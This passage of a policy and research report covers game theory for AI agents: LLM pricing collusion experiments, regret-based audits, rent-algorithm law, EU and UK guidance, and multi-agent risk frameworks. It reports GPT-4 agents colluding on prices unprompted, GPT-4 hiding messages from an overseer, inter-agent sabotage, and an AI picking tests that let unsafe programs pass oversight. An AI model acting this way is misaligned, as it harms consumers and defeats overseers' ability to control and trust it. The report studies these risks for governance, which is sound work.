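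The researchers told the models to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. They compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. In one version, they repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. In the other, they noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions of the instructions. With the version that stressed profitability, they were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the firms' combined profits were close to the maximum. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about competitors, so regulators would find it hard to tell from a firm's instructions whether its software was likely to collude.

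Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause. They split the models' notes into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because such remarks were rare, the researchers also tested whether they affected prices. They returned to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the market again from there. Prices were substantially higher. This experiment is stronger evidence than the models' own explanations, which may not reflect what drives their choices.

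The price data also fitted a pattern of rewards and punishments. When one firm cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the effect faded over several rounds. This pattern alone is weaker evidence of collusion, because in this market a firm can earn more by lowering its price in response to a cheaper rival, even if the cut isn't meant as punishment. For example, a firm facing a price of $1.66 would earn most by charging about $1.56.

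GPT-4 is now old, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2. They held when the firms used different algorithms, when demand was uneven or noisy, and in a type of auction. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found related behaviour among models that chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. When they had several products to sell, the models divided the market between them.

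### Doubts about real markets

Q-learning itself is an unlikely threat. Calvano's algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and at one price an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. Fish and colleagues also cite work by Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, among others, for the objection that a competitor could easily exploit such an algorithm, so firms would have little reason to use it. Ibrahim Abada and colleagues have raised the possibility of "collusion by mistake", in which algorithms stop experimenting too early and get stuck at high prices without any threat of retaliation to hold them there. Customers pay just as much in that case, but the prices would probably collapse as soon as one firm bought better software.

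Language models avoid the first of these problems because they are already trained. If prices are set hourly, 300 rounds take less than two weeks. How the models would behave outside the experiment is less clear. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticises earlier studies for using identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, while real sellers may use different models, instructions and information.

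The theory gives some reason to expect differences between agents to matter. In the example with two firms, an agent that gives most weight to this week's sales and has a discount factor below 0.4 will undercut, however patient its rival is. Collusion is also harder with more sellers. If products are identical, an undercutter takes the whole market, and the required discount factor is 1 − 1/*n* for *n* firms, or 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. Hourly repricing would satisfy even the condition for ten firms. Their greater difficulty is settling on the same high price and noticing who departed from it, which the folk theorem assumes they can do. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that even among Q-learning algorithms, stable high prices depend on the timing of moves and on what the sellers can observe.

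Field data could settle much of this, but businesses have only just begun to let language models set prices, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as early users of generative AI for pricing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint Anthropic has released for building shopping and merchant agents. The experiments establish that current technology can collude without instructions to do so, but not how often it happens.

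### An audit based on regret

If a court cannot find an agreement, it could look at the prices themselves. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline and colleagues proposed doing this by measuring a seller's regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned with different prices.

The auditor takes all the rounds in which the seller charged a particular price *p* and finds the replacement price *p′* that would have earned the most in those rounds, with the rivals' prices unchanged. It does this for every price that the seller used and averages the gains over all *T* rounds:

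calibrated regret = (1/*T*) × Σₚ max over *p′* of Σ (profit from *p′* − profit from *p*),

where the inner sum covers the rounds in which the seller charged *p*. Under the proposal, a seller is not colluding if this number shrinks towards zero over time.

In the example, two firms that always charge $1.47 have no regret. If both always charge $1.92, each could have earned $41.2 instead of $33.7 by charging less, so each has a regret of $7.5 per round. The calculation deliberately ignores how the rival would have responded to the lower price. A seller that passes up $7.5 every round is behaving as if it feared retaliation, and the auditor can establish this without any evidence of communication.

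A simpler measure compares the seller's record with the best single price for the whole period, but it can miss collusion. Suppose a seller charged a high price in some rounds and a low price in an equal number of others. A medium price would have earned it $7 more in each high-price round and $7 less in each low-price round. These differences cancel, so the medium price looks no better overall, but calibrated regret still includes the $7 from the high-price rounds. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, also prove that an opponent can manipulate an algorithm into charging high prices if the algorithm is good only by the simpler measure.

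The auditor needs records of the seller's prices and sales, and a way to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. The original test required the algorithm to give every price some chance of being chosen, so that the records would contain information about all of them. Hartline and colleagues' refined test drops this requirement. It calculates the highest regret compatible with the data, so a seller fails if its records contain too little information to rule out collusion.

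The original paper also specifies how reliable a test must be. If the regulator chooses a target of $2 per round, for instance, a seller with a regret of $4 or more must fail with high probability, and a seller below $2 should pass. Sellers in between may pass or fail. A seller with a good algorithm can modify it to collect the necessary data, though this takes a little more time and slightly reduces profit.

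Hartline and colleagues point out that an algorithm can pass their test by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. In the example, the monopoly price for two firms with costs of $1 is $1.92, which would be the competitive price if their costs were about $1.53. A firm could therefore charge the full monopoly price and still appear to be competing to an auditor who did not know its costs. Access to the firm's accounts would help the auditor, but costs are often hard to assign to a single product.

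A seller that is bad at setting prices would also fail the test. Failing would not prove an agreement, so a regulator would need a new law to punish sellers for failing. The audit is still at the proof stage on the five-stage scale, and no competition authority appears to have adopted it.

### RealPage and the man called Bob

The largest legal dispute over pricing algorithms involves a different mechanism. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, RealPage collects information from competing landlords, including private data on leases and occupancy, and feeds it into a common algorithm. ProPublica reported on the software in October 2022, and tenants then sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The US Justice Department and several states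 later filed their own case.

The legal theory of a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a central party instead of talking to each other, is much older than pricing software. Maureen Ohlhausen, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested in 2017 that people replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

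Courts have been much less receptive to claims that don't involve shared confidential data. Federal judges dismissed cases against hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City that used the same pricing software, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that the hotels pooled confidential data or had agreed to follow the software's recommendations.

The federal case against RealPage itself ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Under the terms the Justice Department announced in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data to generate current recommendations, and may train its models on such data only once the data is at least 12 months old. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to the tenants' settlements. According to the official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No.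 II)*, the settlements total $359,925,000 and the court had not decided who was right. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. The District of Columbia's case continues, but a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

Equilibrium research, including the experiments with Q-learning, had little influence on the complaints and the decree, which are about who shares data with whom.

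### California's AB 325

California's law is a better test because its legislators knew about the research. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, cites Calvano and colleagues twice, once for the finding that pricing algorithms can raise prices and once for the concern that they could "learn" to collude. The Assembly committee's analysis also describes how learning algorithms might detect and punish price cuts. The research had therefore reached an adopter's document on the five-stage scale.

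AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt its recommendations. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the law as defining such an algorithm as any methodology "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price. The Senate analysis justifies the prohibitions with Ohlhausen's Bob analogy and states that the bill does not affect separate algorithms that happen to use the same data.

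The May 2025 version of the bill was broader than the final one. Under that version, a firm would have broken the law if it used a common algorithm and should have known that another firm was using it for similar products. Business groups objected that this would prohibit ordinary pricing tools.

The two firms in Fish and colleagues' main experiment could charge close to the monopoly price without breaking this law. Both used GPT-4, and each gave it the other's prices, so GPT-4 might count as a common pricing algorithm. But the firms had no agreement and nobody coerced them.

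AB 325 makes it easier to start a case in California. Plaintiffs there no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action, which is the hardest part of the federal standard to meet when software sets the prices. They still have to plausibly allege an agreement and later prove it. The change could let customers obtain a firm's instructions, logs and test results, and perhaps learn whether its software was designed to avoid price wars.

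### New York's rent law

New York's law covers only housing and is even more clearly a response to RealPage. Multifamily Dive (2026) describes it as the first statewide ban on using algorithms to set rents. The law took effect in December 2025 and prohibits helping landlords agree not to compete, including through software with a "coordinating function". Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) gives the example of a provider that combines price information from several landlords to recommend rents. Landlords are also liable if they follow such recommendations knowingly or with reckless disregard.

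The legal text is built around agreements, shared data and a common intermediary, and nothing in it appears to draw on equilibrium research. A landlord whose own software tracks rivals' advertisements and learns not to undercut them would probably fall outside the law's main focus.

Part of the law is not currently in force. RealPage sued, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech, and on 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision on landlords who follow them. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* reports that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech and called her decision a "close call". New York asked her to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request in October, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The reasoning could affect other laws on price recommendations.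 An agent that sets prices directly may be harder to defend as speech, because it makes no recommendations.

### Guidance in Europe and Britain

The European Union and the United Kingdom prohibit agreements between competitors as well as "concerted practices", a term that covers looser forms of contact. But the EU's Court of Justice has long allowed firms to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, so these laws are also difficult to apply to two algorithms that merely react to each other's public prices.

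The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors discuss algorithms in the chapter on exchanging information. Under the guidelines, a firm is responsible for the prices its algorithm sets, much as it is for what an employee does. The guidelines acknowledge that algorithms can make it easier to detect and punish price cuts, which is also the central point of the theory, but their practical advice concerns shared information and common suppliers. Fish and colleagues have presented their work in a seminar series run by the Commission's competition department. Officials there clearly follow the research, but this does not show that they have used it.

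Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has engaged with the research more openly. In a 2018 paper on pricing algorithms, it judged hub-and-spoke arrangements to be the most immediate risk, and in a 2021 review it discussed Calvano's experiments. Both are non-binding research papers. Its formal 2023 guidance, like the Commission's, deals mainly with information exchange.

Firms may have a reason to use the research before any legislature does. Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department, warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote. He expects companies to understand how their pricing technology works. To find out, a company could let two copies of its pricing agent compete in a simulated market and calculate their regret from its true costs.

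## Risk reports, standards and government research agendas

California's legislators could draw on years of experiments with pricing algorithms and on a long legal tradition of punishing collusion. Officials who write safety rules for AI agents in general have less to work with, because few agents with different owners have interacted so far. They rely on researchers to describe what might go wrong. Official texts can cite this research or borrow its terms without changing what companies have to do, or they can use it to impose new requirements.

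### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses many of the terms from this research. It classifies failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the report, and its 44 authors include Clifton, Conitzer and Oesterheld, as well as employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

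"Miscoordination" occurs when agents with the same goal fail to reach it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

"Conflict" means that agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without making anyone worse off. This definition covers wars, lawsuits, overfishing and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two agents undercut each other until they provide the worst possible service.

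"Collusion" occurs when agents cooperate although they are supposed to compete or check each other. In one experiment the report cites, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion come from the agents' incentives, so more capable agents could make them worse. Game theory is most useful for these two problems, because improving each agent separately does not remove those incentives.

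The report contains 13 case studies. Three describe historical events, seven come from other researchers' work and three are new experiments. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary published with it, most of the dynamics the report describes had not yet emerged. Some have since emerged, at least in experiments. For example, Anthropic observed sabotage between agents with conflicting orders.

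### How much of the report rests on theorems

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven "risk factors", conditions that can lead to any of the three failures. Game theory supports some of these much better than others:

| Risk factor | Main theory behind it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Economics of bargaining and disclosure | Theorems, with long experience from human markets |
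| Commitment and trust | Program equilibrium, theory of conflict | Theorems, few applications |
| Selection pressures | Evolutionary game theory | Formal models, early simulations with language models |
| Destabilising dynamics | Mathematics of dynamical systems | Results for simple learning algorithms, stock market crashes |
| Network effects | Network science | Models and experiments |
| Emergent agency | No settled theory | Experiments |
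| Multi-agent security | Computer security | Demonstrated attacks |

The theory is strongest for information asymmetry. Suppose three people are selling used cars worth $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and buyers cannot tell the cars apart. Buyers will pay at most the average of $4,000, so the owner of the best car withdraws it. George Akerlof showed in 1970 how a market can collapse this way.

Now suppose each owner can get a free inspection certificate that nobody can forge. The owner of the best car shows one and receives $6,000. A car without a certificate must then be worth $2,000 or $4,000, so buyers offer $3,000, and the owner of the second car shows a certificate too. Only the worst car is left without one, so buyers know it is worth $2,000. Economists call this "unravelling".

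AI agents may be able to make more disclosures of this kind than people can, for example by letting others check their code. An agent may still withhold information that the other side could use against it. Hammond and colleagues cite DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) on agents that reveal private information only if doing so will not leave them worse off. Conditional disclosure of this sort can create new efficient equilibria.

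Other risk factors depend on different mathematics. A single Q-learning algorithm, the kind in Calvano's pricing experiments, settles on the best strategy under modest conditions, but several learning at once may cycle through strategies and never settle. Hammond and colleagues therefore consider equilibrium analysis too static for agents that keep adapting to each other. They also cite research in which chaotic behaviour becomes typical as the number of learning agents grows, though they knew of no case among leading AI systems.

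Network effects can occur even when agents don't act strategically. In one of the report's experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first it could answer about 96 per cent of factual questions about an article from the text, but after eight rewrites it could answer fewer than 60 per cent.

An official who warns about errors spreading from agent to agent may therefore have learned from this report without using any game theory. The game theory is strong on commitment and transparency, but Hammond and colleagues describe many of those results as "still very much theoretical in nature".

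### The European Code of Practice

The report's terms have come closest to regulation in the European Union. The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to fulfil them. Providers may choose not to sign the code and show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. But the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted the code as adequate in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce the underlying duties from August 2026. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text.

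The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies that have signed it to identify the large-scale ("systemic") risks a model creates, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable before releasing the model. An appendix lists possible sources of these risks, including ten "model propensities". The list of propensities ends with "colluding" with other AI systems and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them, which are the three failure modes of Hammond and colleagues. Interactions with other AI systems also appear in a separate list of contextual factors.

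A source of risk carries less weight than a "specified systemic risk", which every signatory has to assess. The four specified risks are: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of them is defined by interactions between agents. The Code includes "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identifications and special communication protocols, as only one of eight examples of safety measures. A company could apparently comply without ever testing two models together, as long as it considered collusion and recorded why it saw no systemic risk from it.

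Collusion might still become relevant through loss of control, one of the four specified risks. Companies have to describe how they use a model to oversee other models. If a company relies on one model to monitor another and the two collude, people could lose control of both, so a careful assessment of this risk would have to test for collusion.

### Who gets the credit

Tilli's account of the Cooperative AI Foundation's work reports that the foundation took part in the public consultation on the Code and argued for including multi-agent risks, but it does not name any passage that the drafters changed in response. The foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024), from the same period, calls for identifiers for agents, tools to track their behaviour, and trial environments that test several interacting agents instead of one.

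The final text of the Code includes the subject on its list, possibly because of the foundation's efforts, and gives identification and incident monitoring as optional examples. Its examples of evaluation methods include simulations and adversarial testing, but no test designed for groups of agents, which the foundation had wanted.

Even this much is hard to attribute to the foundation, which was one of many participants. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the first consultation and 354 on the first draft. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the multi-agent risk report with 43 others, was also a vice-chair of the drafting. But work on the Code began in 2024, before that report came out, so some of the Code's wording may be older than the report. The shared vocabulary is good evidence that the field's ideas reached the drafters, but it doesn't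 show which person or paper brought them.

Later descriptions make the Code sound stronger than it is. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (2025), Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, who both work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, call it the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from interactions between agents, and write that it clarifies providers' obligations to mitigate them. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a 2026 policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren writes that the Code "requires" techniques for safe agent ecosystems, but the Code lists them only as examples. A reader who relied on these accounts would think the Code had changed a requirement, when it had only borrowed a term.

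### What the AI Act itself requires

Article 72(2) of the AI Act sets a firmer duty than the Code. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, must include interactions with other AI systems when they monitor their products after release. This is the strongest European requirement on interactions, but the multi-agent risk report could not have influenced it, because legislators adopted the Act in 2024, before the report existed.

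Nugteren argues that the duty is hard to fulfil because each provider sees only its own part of an interaction. Nobody has to combine the findings when a problem involves several companies' systems. Reports of serious incidents are also divided, since providers of general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office and providers of high-risk systems to national authorities.

Testing before release has a similar gap, because a test of one model's tendency to collude cannot detect behaviour that arises only when particular models interact. Nugteren cites an experiment by Erik Jones and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases, while each alone did so in under 3 per cent. No company can test its model with every possible partner, so Nugteren suggests that companies test typical situations, such as competitive pressure or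 conflicting instructions, and disclose if they have not tested a model with others.

In May 2026 the Commission proposed guidelines that would close part of the gap. If several linked components together influence a high-risk decision, they would count as one system, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts. As Nugteren points out, this would not cover agents that belong to different companies and serve different purposes. For example, a shopping agent and a seller's agent that reach a bad bargain would not count as one system.

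Technical standards could fill in the details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on standards that Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz expected to replace the Code by 2027. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) lists Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the responsible committee, as a speaker in a seminar due to take place in September 2026. The foundation evidently has access to him, but a panel invitation doesn't show that its work will influence the text of a standard.

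### Cascading errors and Australia's three tiers

Other governments' documents seem to cover the less strategic part of the subject. According to Nugteren, Singapore's framework for AI agents warns that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that errors can grow as they pass between agents. More than 30 countries back the international report. These warnings are about reliability and would apply even if all the agents had the same owner and the same goal.

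An Australian report goes into more detail. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide agent systems into three tiers according to who can set the rules:

1. Singular governance: one organisation controls all the agents.
2. Federated governance: several organisations' agents meet under rules that the organisations have agreed on.
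3. Open environments: agents meet on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge.

As in the Traveler's Dilemma, the remedy depends on who owns the agents. A company can impose a rule on its own agents, but two companies have to agree on one, and on the open internet there may be nobody to agree with. Reid and colleagues make this practical by identifying who can act on each risk.

Most failures in the first tier have little to do with incentives. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), an official summary, describes an experiment in which one agent invented a list of contacts. A second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that somebody had damaged a real list, and they kept trying to recover the list even though people repeatedly told them it had never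 existed. Suggested remedies include fixed message formats, a mixture of different models, and checkpoints to return to.

Game theory appears in the second tier. The summary compares strategic failures among agents to bad-faith bargaining, tacit collusion and the tragedy of the commons, in which people exhaust a shared resource. In its example of collusion, two sellers' agents each raise a price by $1, notice that the other has matched the increase instead of undercutting it, and continue.

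The suggested controls only partly fit this example. Restricting agents to structured messages makes secret agreements harder, but these two agents exchange no messages and need only see each other's prices. Another control triggers an automatic stop when prices change in sync. This would produce false alarms, because competing sellers also change their prices together when costs rise. Hartline's regret test, which measures how much profit a seller passes up by not undercutting, targets the problem more directly. The summary's diagnosis comes from economists, but its remedies come mainly from software engineering and security.

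In the third tier, one agent can pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. For example, it could register four identities that recommend each other and so earn an undeserved reputation. Reputation theory usually assumes that each player has a single identity, so anyone applying it on the open internet must first ensure that this is true. The summary suggests giving each person one basic credential and linking all of that person's agents to it.

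The Australian report by Reid and colleagues creates no duties, makes no policy recommendations, and carries a notice that it does not commit the government to any course of action. But it shows that a government was willing to pay for an analysis of conflict and collusion between agents, and it gives officials a reason to ask who owns the agents before they choose a rule.

### Five proposals from a workshop

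In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo based on a workshop that it had held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Forty experts took part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists five areas for action. The third column of the table is an assessment of how much each owes to game theory:

| Area | Proposed measures | Link to game theory |
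|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent identifiers, registers of models | Strong, though ordinary accountability also requires it |
| Evaluate | Tests of agents that interact, including for conflict and collusion | Partial: theory suggests what to test |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring, automatic containment | Weak: stock exchanges already halt trading in a crash |
| Report | Channels for reporting incidents early | Weak: aviation has long had them |
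| Incentivise | Liability, insurance, rules for public purchasing | Strong: these change the payoffs |

For identification, theory can help to answer how reliable an identifier has to be. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and suppose that agents refuse to cooperate with anyone they know to have defected. Defecting gains an agent 1 point now. If others recognise it afterwards, it loses 2 points in every later round, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) points today at a discount factor of δ. If others recognise it only with probability *q*, and otherwise welcome it as a newcomer, cooperation is stable when

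*q* × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

At δ = 0.8 the left side is 8*q*, so agents need to recognise only one defector in eight. At δ = 0.5 they need to recognise one in two, and at δ = 1/3 every one. A marketplace where agents expect to trade often can therefore manage with imperfect identifiers, while one with mostly one-off deals needs much better identifiers or a different mechanism.

When several companies' agents cause harm together, dividing liability among the companies can leave none of them with a financial reason to prevent it. In a hypothetical example, three companies' agents will cause $900 of damage unless one company spends $400 on a safeguard. If a court divides the damages equally, each company pays $300, so none will spend $400 to avoid paying its share, even though the safeguard would cost less than half as much as the damage. If each company were liable for the full $900, any one of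 them would have reason to buy the safeguard if the others did not, but each would still prefer that another company buy it.

A court might instead try to find the company at fault, but this can be difficult even with complete records. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5 per cent of the time, and the step where it went wrong 14.2 per cent of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the records and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the cases. A liability rule that depends on finding the single responsible agent would often punish the wrong company.

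The foundation had already called for identifiers and multi-agent tests in 2024, so two of the five areas restate earlier requests. The memo adds a division of labour between developers, regulators and insurers. No authority appears to have adopted the memo, which is only three months old.

### Britain's research agenda

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body without regulatory powers, includes game theory in its agenda for alignment research. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, one part of that agenda, AISI asks economists for help with information design, robust mechanism design, bounded rationality, and questions about open-source game theory, collusion and commitment. It cites Hammond and colleagues in several places, along with Tennenholtz's 2004 paper on program equilibrium and recent work by Oesterheld.

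Much of the agenda is about a human overseer trying to keep control of an AI system that may have goals of its own. The two are not bargaining as equals, and their relationship differs from the one that cooperative AI usually studies.

Information design is the study of what a player chooses to reveal. The agenda refers to a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, whose example involves a prosecutor and a judge. In an AI version, a system has written 100 programs, of which 30 are safe, and wants the overseer to approve as many as possible. The overseer cannot tell which are safe, but approves the programs that pass a test chosen by the AI system if at least half of those programs are safe.

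With a perfect test, the overseer would approve only the 30 safe programs. The AI system can get more approved by choosing a test that passes all 30 safe programs and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Exactly half of the programs that pass are safe, which is enough for the overseer to approve all 60, even though it knows how the test works. If the overseer commits in advance to requiring that three in four passing programs be safe, the AI system's best choice is a test that passes the 30 safe programs and only 10 unsafe ones. The stricter standard keeps out 20 unsafe programs without losing any safe ones. AISI wants to know whether such methods still work with more complicated messages and with overseers who make mistakes.

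Robust mechanism design deals with unforeseen actions. Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that an employer who doesn't know everything an agent could do gets the highest guaranteed payoff by paying it a fixed share of the output. Suppose the one known method produces output worth 100 and costs the agent 25. With a half share, the agent can earn 50 − 25 = 25. It will choose an unknown method only if that earns it at least 25, so the output must be worth at least 50, and the employer also gets at least 25.

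AISI points out that the proof assumes no action can do the employer severe harm. Suppose an unknown method costs the agent nothing, produces 200 nine times out of ten and otherwise causes a loss of 10,000 that falls entirely on the employer. The agent, which receives half of the output, expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 and chooses this method. The employer expects 90 − 1,000 = −910. In its agenda, AISI asks what the best contract would be when such losses are possible, which is the case that matters for advanced AI.

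The work on bounded rationality is about predicting what powerful systems will do. Researchers can extrapolate from current models, or assume either perfect players or players with limited computing power. These approaches may give different answers about "debate", a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can find the truth. AISI asks whether behavioural economics or other fields would give still different predictions.

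The fourth area is closest to cooperative AI, though the danger is often that a monitor will cooperate with the system it watches. One question in the agenda is how much agents can see of each other before they start to cooperate or collude. The agenda also refers researchers to the open problems in the 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell.

At least one project supported by AISI, the machine-checked theory by Duclaux and colleagues, has produced the kind of theoretical results AISI requested on these questions. The agenda brings open-source game theory to the stage on the five-stage scale where an adopter's document mentions it, but the agenda is a request for research and contains no rule for developers.

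AISI also asks for a precise definition of "independence" between AI models, because safety methods that depend on it rarely specify what they require. Banning messages between a monitor and the system it watches would not be enough to make them independent, since two copies of one model could overlook the same fault without agreeing to do so, much as the copies of Claude in Anthropic's Prisoner's Dilemma all defected at once.

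## Why results stall before adoption

In its agenda, AISI asks for more theory, but much of the existing theory has never gone beyond a proof or a laboratory test. Some of the obstacles are mathematical, and others come from the way companies own, train and sell AI agents.

### Two good equilibria and no agreement

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one outcome that both sides would call cooperation. Real deals usually have several, and the parties prefer different ones. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study a small game in which two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky and get nothing unless they choose the same composer (A's payoff first):

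| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, both matching pairs of choices are efficient Nash equilibria, but player A prefers the one where both choose Bach, and player B prefers the one where both choose Stravinsky. If each plays its part in its preferred equilibrium, their choices don't match and both get 0. A theorem that a good equilibrium exists therefore doesn't guarantee that the players will reach one.

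There is a third equilibrium, in which A chooses Bach two times in three and B chooses it one time in three. The players then match four times in nine, and on average A earns 1.33 and B earns 0.67. Both would earn more if one of them always gave in to the other.

Different principles of fairness favour different outcomes. Bach gives the larger total, 5 points against 4, while Stravinsky is better for whoever gets less. A coin toss that both players can see yields 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, John Nash's criterion. Two companies could each build a different one of these principles into their agents and discover the conflict only when the agents met.

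Stastny and colleagues trained learning agents separately and then paired them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the paired agents typically still cooperated. In repeated games like the one above, they did somewhat worse if both followed the same principle of fairness, and much worse if they followed different ones. In one game, some agents treated actions based on the other's principle as cheating and punished them.

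The researchers addressed this by giving an agent a list of acceptable principles. When the agent noticed that its partner was following a different principle, it chose again at random from its list. Coordination then failed only if the two lists had no principle in common. The drawback is that the outcome favors a partner with a short list. In the table above, a flexible A that meets a stubborn B gets 2 points instead of 4.

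Choosing among equilibria is easier if someone other than the players does it. A marketplace can announce that a coin toss will decide, much as the vote in *CoopEval* settled which contract a group would use. Conitzer and Oesterheld think the selection problem has had too little attention, partly because AI researchers have worked so much on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In those games, any equilibrium strategy is as good as any other. They also cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in repeated games and program games, even though both have cooperative equilibria.

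### What computational hardness does and does not rule out

Agents may also be unable to find an equilibrium. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players can randomise. But finding one in a two-player game is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. No known method solves every large problem in this class quickly. Finding the best equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff, is NP-hard, which most computer scientists regard as stronger evidence that no fast method exists.

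Christos Papadimitriou, who helped prove the first result, says in Communications of the ACM that such findings give the Nash equilibrium "very serious credibility problems". It is hard to believe that traders will find the equilibrium of a large market if no computer can.

An approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies, can still be hard to compute. The classic method for a game with *N* actions per player takes about *N* to the power of (log *N*)/ε² steps, so halving the error quadruples the exponent. In a game with 100 actions, an exponent of 5 would rise to 20, and the number of steps would rise from 10¹⁰ to 10⁴⁰. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that, if two conjectures about hardness are true, no method can do much better when the permitted error is small. *The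 computational intractability of not worst-responding* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains intractable in general even if players only have to avoid their worst possible replies.

These results concern the hardest cases among large games. The Prisoner's Dilemma can be solved without a search. Equilibria of two-player repeated games are also easier to compute than those of one-off games, because the folk theorem shows how to construct them. A platform designer can also avoid the search by choosing an outcome first and then writing rules to support it. Checking that no player gains by deviating means going through each player's alternatives, which is quick unless there are an enormous number of them.

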